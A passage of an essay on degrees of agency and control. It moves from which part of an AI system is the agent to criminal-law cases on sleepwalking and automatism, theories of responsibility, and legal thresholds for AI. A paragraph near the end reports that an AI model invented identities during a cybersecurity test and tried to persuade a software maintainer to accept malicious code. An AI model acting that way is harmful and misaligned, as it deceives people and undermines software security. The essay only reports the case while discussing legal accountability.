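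The learning line directs her attention to training, which can leave tendencies that show up where they are no use. One model on a simple grid, for example, kept fetching a key that opened nothing. The line tells her less about what the agent has picked up from the records since midnight. She would learn most from a profile, which would show that the agent makes long plans and can change a great deal without help, so it may well look for a way round the lock. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* even includes a non-agentic level at the bottom of each scale, so she could rate the thermostat too. But a profile can make it easy to overlook whose abilities it describes.

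Three things in the firm's office could be the agent:

- The model is a large file of settings. It came out of training, it does nothing until a program runs it, and thousands of other firms may be using it at the same moment.
- The running instance is one copy at work on one task, with its own instructions and its own record of the night so far.
- The whole system also includes the tools, the stored notes, the permissions and the program that keeps the loop going.

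Ferreira treats the whole system as the agent, describing it as the loop that these components make possible. This explains why the bottom three rows of the five-system table differ in almost everything the profile measures, even though they share a model. If the manager takes away the agent's permission to change records, the agent's efficacy drops but the model doesn't change. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil care about individuals with their own histories, which suggests that the agent is the running instance together with its memory. Few people have a good reason to treat the model alone as the agent, but people do so whenever they ask whether Claude or GPT is an agent.

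Whether we treat each instance of a model or the model itself as the possible agent affects how many agents there are and what goals they have. Suppose one instance of a model bargains for the buyer of a house and another bargains for the seller. The two instances are candidates for agency with opposite goals, but the model they share has neither goal.

Whether an AI system passes a test for agency also depends on which part of it is assessed. A cat learns, plans and acts as one animal, but an AI system can divide this work among its parts. If a system learned from experience, planned its work and changed some records, the model did most of the learning, the instance did the planning, and changing the records required tools. Someone might argue that the system passes several tests at once, but that argument combines what different parts did.

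## Decisions that need a yes or no

The manager with the locked database can work from a profile, but a jury has to return a verdict. Criminal courts have long had to turn differences in control into yes-or-no rulings, in cases involving reflexes, habits, trances and a killing by a sleepwalker.

### The voluntary act requirement

In most English-speaking countries, people are generally guilty of a crime only if they did something voluntarily, or failed to do something they could have done. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US states to draw on, lists what doesn't count as a voluntary act:

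- a reflex or convulsion;
- a movement during unconsciousness or sleep;
- conduct during hypnosis or resulting from hypnotic suggestion;
- any other movement that isn't a product of the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual".

Under the last phrase, habits count as voluntary. The same is true under Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS §702-201*, which defines a voluntary act as one performed "consciously or habitually". The man who brakes with his mind on something else has therefore acted voluntarily. So, presumably, has the man who puts his keys down without noticing, although Rigato groups him with patients who can't stop their own hands. Including habits makes practical sense because much of driving is habitual, and a driver who hit a cyclist while thinking about dinner could otherwise say that he hadn't acted.

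The Code is less clear about idle movements. If a woman idly swings her foot and kicks over a candle, the swing may or may not be a product of her effort or determination. The Code gives examples of involuntary movement but no general definition of "voluntary" that would settle the question. Husak (2007) writes in *Rethinking the Act Requirement* that legal theorists are deeply divided about basic questions here and seldom acknowledge it.

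The requirement is also easier to meet than it seems, because the conduct only has to include a voluntary act. In a New York case from 1956, a man who knew he was prone to epileptic seizures had one while driving and killed four children. He couldn't control his movements during the seizure, but he had chosen to drive, so the court allowed the prosecution to go ahead.

### A killing during sleep

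In the early hours of 24 May 1987, a 23-year-old Canadian named Kenneth Parks drove 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law, then drove to a police station and said he had killed two people. He had gambling debts and had lost his job for stealing about $30,000 from his employer. But he got on well with his parents-in-law, and the family had planned a supper that day to talk about his problems.

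Parks, who was charged with murder and attempted murder, said he had been sleepwalking. *R. v. Parks* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in the case, describes the testimony of five defence doctors, all of whom believed him. One explained that in deep sleep the cortex, which controls thought and voluntary movement, is "effectively in coma", while deeper parts of the brain can still control movement and responses. The doctors also testified that a sleepwalker can't form intentions or carry out a plan made while awake, and that Parks couldn't have stopped what he was doing. The prosecution had experts in the courtroom but didn't call them. The jury acquitted Parks of murder, the judge acquitted him of attempted murder, and the Supreme Court upheld both acquittals.

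By then the dispute was about what kind of acquittal he should get. The law calls behaviour like his automatism. If it comes from a "disease of the mind", the verdict is insanity, and the state can detain the defendant. Otherwise he goes free. Justice La Forest wrote that a judge deciding whether a condition is a disease of the mind has to weigh policy as well as medicine, including whether the danger is likely to recur and whether other defendants could fake the condition.

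A year earlier, the English Court of Appeal had upheld an insanity verdict for a man named Burgess, who hit a friend on the head with a video recorder, apparently while sleepwalking. The medical evidence differed, because experts in that case described sleepwalking as a treatable abnormality. But the evidence in both cases was that further violence was extremely unlikely, as Grant and Spitz (1993) point out in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*. Neither court thought the sleepwalker had acted voluntarily, so their disagreement was about what should happen to him afterwards, not about agency.

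Grant and Spitz also complain that the Canadian judges hardly discussed what Parks did. He didn't lash out at whoever was nearest, and they ask what directed the drive to that particular house if his mind didn't. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci (2017), in *Pushing the Margins of Responsibility*, conclude that at least some of his behaviour was genuine action. It was goal-directed, well coordinated and responsive to his surroundings, since the route had at least four sets of traffic lights. It also depended on things Parks in particular had learned, such as the way to the house.

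These are good reasons not to class the drive with convulsions, but they don't show that Parks should have gone to prison. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci agree with the acquittal. Morse (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, calls such behaviour "actish". He says everyone agrees that Parks wasn't responsible, but commentators disagree about why. Some think Parks didn't act at all, while others think he acted but deserved an excuse because his divided consciousness had disabled his ability to reason. The answer affects who has to prove what at trial and what the state may do with the defendant afterwards.

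### Impaired control at the wheel

English law makes automatism hard to establish. In *A-G Ref (No 2 of 1992)*, a lorry driver had crashed into cars parked on the hard shoulder of a motorway, killing two people. He said that a long journey on straight, flat roads had put him in a state known as driving without awareness, which The Independent's law report described as trance-like, with reduced or imperfect awareness. The jury acquitted him. The Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal whether such a state could amount to automatism, and in May 1993 the court ruled that it couldn't. The defence requires "a total destruction of voluntary control", so impaired or partial control isn't enough. An expert witness had accepted that a driver in this state keeps some control and can still steer.

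Under this rule, any control at all makes an act voluntary, just as any bend at all makes a rod bent. A driver with very little control therefore acts voluntarily, as does one who is wide awake.

Parks, though, controlled his car much better than the lorry driver did. He found his way across 23 kilometres at night, while the lorry driver failed to steer clear of parked cars. If the law is to treat the lorry driver's steering as voluntary and Parks's as involuntary, the best candidate for the difference is whether they could have taken over, since it can't be how well they steered. Someone in a motorway trance can usually come out of it when something unusual happens, whereas the doctors thought that Parks couldn't have stopped. Similarly, Frankfurt's driver who coasts downhill is in control because he is ready to step in. But readiness comes in degrees too, and the lorry driver can't have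 been very ready, since he didn't come round in time.

Other lawyers draw the line elsewhere. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *4.2 Voluntariness*, a guide to Australia's federal criminal code, an act isn't voluntary if impaired consciousness deprives the person of the will to act. Someone could meet that condition without being unconscious. Yeo (2001), in *Putting Voluntariness Back into Automatism*, argues that courts are wrong to ask about consciousness and should ask whether the person was totally unable to control what they did. Courts would then at least consider whether Parks could have stopped, instead of how deeply he was asleep.

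### A third category

A legislature could also give courts a third option between voluntary and involuntary acts. In *Crime and Consciousness*, Denno (2002) argues that the voluntary act requirement reflects the psychology of the 1950s and should take account of newer research. In a short essay on the same work, *How psychological research on consciousness can enlighten the criminal law*, she proposes classifying acts as voluntary, involuntary or semi-voluntary.

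Denno's main reason is that consciousness comes in degrees, so a rule that divides people into the conscious and the unconscious has no scientific basis. She also thinks the division does more harm in the voluntary act requirement than elsewhere in criminal law. That requirement is, at least in theory, the first filter, so it has to sort people with the widest range of mental states. A defendant judged unconscious goes free, while one judged conscious may face life in prison or, in parts of the United States, execution. Courts have more options later, when they consider the defendant's state of mind, because the *Model Penal Code* distinguishes four levels of culpability.

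She suggests that Parks's conduct could be semi-voluntary under the proposal if courts defined unconsciousness more narrowly and looked harder at his supposedly good relations with his parents-in-law. He may have had some hidden hostility towards them because they had become involved in his finances. A court could then dismiss the case conditionally, and prosecutors could revive it if he stopped his treatment or committed another crime.

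This example shows a serious problem with the proposal. Denno argues against a full acquittal by considering how brutal the attack was, the earlier theft, and whether the public would feel confident knowing that Parks was free and unsupervised. None of these affects how much control he had at the time. A semi-voluntary act should involve partial control or partial awareness, but her category seems also to cover people whom courts are nervous about releasing. Any hidden hostility would help explain why he went to that house, but it wouldn't show that he was partly in control when he got there.

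Yeo's argument suggests another objection, that control need not rise and fall with consciousness even if consciousness comes in degrees. A third category also replaces one disputed boundary with two, and a defendant just above the lower one could face years of conditions that someone just below it would escape.

Morse discusses similar schemes for grading responsibility, though he isn't writing about Denno. He accepts that responsibility comes in degrees but verdicts mostly don't, so many people with serious impairments get more punishment than they deserve. More grades would in principle make punishment fit better, but judges and juries can't reliably detect small differences in responsibility and don't know how much each should reduce the punishment. Morse reports that the Netherlands tried five grades unsuccessfully. He favours a single intermediate grade, with a sentence reduction that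 legislators would fix in advance.

His proposal seems better than Denno's because it treats blame, rather than action, as a matter of degree. A court could then say that a sleepwalker acted and excuse him completely, without deciding whether he only partly acted.

### Equal status for unequal abilities

Under the English rule, a drowsy driver and an alert one have both acted voluntarily, much as students with 45 and 90 marks have both passed an exam. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called this kind of property a range property, and his example was being inside a circle.

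Take a circle with a radius of 1 around the point (0, 0). A point (x, y) is inside it if

x² + y² < 1

The points (0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0) are both inside the unit circle, and although the first is nearer the centre, it is no more inside than the second. Rawls thought the basis of human equality works the same way. People differ in how well they can form a view of what is good for them and in how developed their sense of justice can be, but he held that everyone who has these capacities to a certain minimum degree is entitled to equal justice.

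This shows how unequal abilities can support an equal status, but it doesn't explain the choice of boundary. The point (0.9, 0) is inside a circle of radius 1 and outside a circle of radius 0.8, and its position doesn't determine which circle to draw. The circle example also doesn't explain why being inside should matter when distance from the centre doesn't. Richard Arneson pressed this second objection in 1999, arguing that if an ability is important enough to give people moral status, it is odd that having more of it makes no difference.

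Ian Carter replied in 2011 that respecting people involves declining to measure their abilities once they have reached the minimum. This is an attractive defense of equality among citizens, but it only justifies ignoring differences above the minimum and doesn't settle where the minimum is. It also concerns how to treat people, so it wouldn't help anyone discover whether a bacterium or a sleepwalker is acting.

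Those who think agency requires a threshold therefore still need an argument for their boundary. In law, the argument usually appeals to the boundary's purpose. If partial loss of control were enough for automatism, anyone who let their attention drift while driving might have a defence.

### Degrees of responsibility

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998) offers a test for moral responsibility that, like a verdict, gives a yes or a no. Suppose a woman drives too fast because she is late for work. She is responsible if the process that led her to do so is her own and responds to reasons in two ways:

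- It is *receptive*: it would lead her to recognise an intelligible range of reasons for slowing down, including some moral ones. If she would see one child near the road as a reason to slow down but not five, something has gone wrong.
- It is *reactive*: in at least one possible situation, it would lead her to slow down because there was good reason to.

D. Justin Coates and Philip Swenson turned this into a scale in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Degrees of Responsibility* (2013). They look at how different the situation would have had to be for the person to recognise a good reason or act on it. For example, one speeding driver would have slowed down if her passenger had looked nervous, while another would have done so only for a police car parked across the road. Both pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, but the first is more responsible for speeding because it would have taken much less to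 stop her.

That matches the way people often blame each other, but its two scales can conflict. Someone with an addiction may see clearly why they should stop and still find stopping extremely hard, while someone else may miss most of the reasons but act readily on the few they notice. Reactivity is also hard to measure. Morse argues that nobody has an objective way to tell a person who couldn't resist a temptation from one who merely didn't, and that most supposed failures of control are better understood as failures of reasoning.

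More importantly for the dispute about agency, both drivers were acting. Coates and Swenson describe degrees of responsibility for an action, but we would need a further argument to show that action itself comes in degrees.

Parks falls below the bottom of Fischer and Ravizza's scale, assuming that he would not have responded to any moral reason while he slept. Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci object that theories like this then can't be used to assess him any further. They think he had "marginal responsibility", which means that strangers shouldn't condemn him, but his victims' family could fairly feel some resentment, and he owed them more than the regret one might express about a random accident. They think this because the death resulted from things he did with his own skills and knowledge, and because he was a competent adult before and afterwards.

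The resentment may not be fair. A family might feel much the same towards a driver who had an unforeseeable seizure, and that resentment would be understandable but misplaced. Still, Santoni de Sio and Di Nucci offer a reasonable explanation of why the cases differ, which is that Parks was doing something and the driver having the seizure wasn't. If they are right, an action can be a person's own even though hardly anyone is entitled to blame them for it.

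### Lines for AI systems

People are now drawing lines of this sort for AI, and for several different purposes.

One yes-or-no decision is whether a system matters morally for its own sake. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there was a realistic possibility of conscious or "robustly agentic" AI systems in the near future, and that either property might be enough for moral status. Robust agency, in their sense, requires much more than a bacterium has. At a minimum, a system must set and pursue goals by means of its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and more demanding versions require it to reflect on these or assess them rationally. They recommended that companies estimate how likely a given system is to qualify and take precautions in proportion, rather than try to settle whether it does. Like the probability for Orseau and colleagues'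 triangle, such an estimate measures confidence, not how much the system matters.

A common objection is that nothing can go well or badly for a being that feels nothing, however sophisticated its plans. Others doubt that AI systems meet even the minimum for agency. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that the AI systems of the time had no mental states on either of two leading accounts of mental states, and so couldn't act intentionally. Semler also distinguishes deontic moral agents, whose actions can be wrong, from responsible moral agents, who can also be answerable for their actions. On this view, something could do wrong without being responsible for it, so even moral agency has more than one threshold.

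The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system in order to establish what the law covers. Part of the definition is that the system is designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which the preamble explains as some degree of independence from human involvement. This is another minimum standard, and a very low one, since even a thermostat runs for months without anybody's help. The thermostat is excluded because the definition also requires a system to infer from its input how to produce its output, which rules out systems that only follow rules written by people. Most of the Act's stricter duties depend on what a system is for, such as screening job applicants, rather than on how autonomous it is.

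Legal liability also raises the question of legal agency, which Fourie separates from moral agency and defines as the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. Legal personhood requires only the ability to hold rights or duties, so a newborn is a legal person even though it can't sign a contract. Companies can sign contracts, but few people think this settles whether companies have minds.

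Fourie suggests that sufficiently capable AI systems might one day qualify for legal agency too. He is motivated by cases where harm is hard to trace to any particular human decision. He cites a UK AI Security Institute report that, during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Legal agency for such systems would add a layer of accountability without replacing the responsibility of developers and owners.

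Fourie acknowledges that it is hard to say what a penalty for an AI system would consist of. He responds to the worry that penalties would simply fall on the company by pointing out that employees remain legal agents while doing their jobs. But an employee can lose wages or go to prison. Unless an AI system also has something of its own to lose, a fine would only penalize whoever pays it, and it would be simpler to fine them directly.

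### Whether a legal line is evidence about agency

If different legal systems consistently drew the line in the same place, that might suggest a real threshold. They do agree about convulsions, and nobody seriously proposes to acquit people because they acted from habit, but gradualists and threshold theorists both expect agreement about such clear cases. Legal systems disagree about trances and sleepwalking, where the line's position depends largely on its purpose.

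An English case from the 1960s shows this. A man took LSD and killed his girlfriend, believing she was a snake. He may have had no more idea of what he was doing than Parks did, but the Court of Appeal upheld his manslaughter conviction because he had brought his condition on himself. The rules have also changed without any change in how much control sleepwalkers have. Parks had the benefit of any reasonable doubt about whether he had acted voluntarily, but in 1999 the Supreme Court of Canada decided that defendants who claim automatism must prove it on the balance of probabilities.

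A line would be better evidence if people with quite different purposes drew it independently. The ability to stop comes closest to meeting that test. It seems to separate the lorry driver from Parks in court, it separates most of the rows in Rigato's table, and it is the main reason for counting the movements of O'Shaughnessy's idle tongue as acts. This is some reason to think the ability to intervene is an important part of human agency.

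It is a much weaker reason to think that agency begins there, because courts apply their test only to beings they might punish. The doctor who said that Parks's cortex was effectively in a coma added that the deeper structures still at work had evolved in "lower animals" to deal with going places and eating things. This was a good reason not to convict him of murder. But if it also showed that he wasn't acting, it would be hard to explain how an animal that relies mainly on such structures ever acts.
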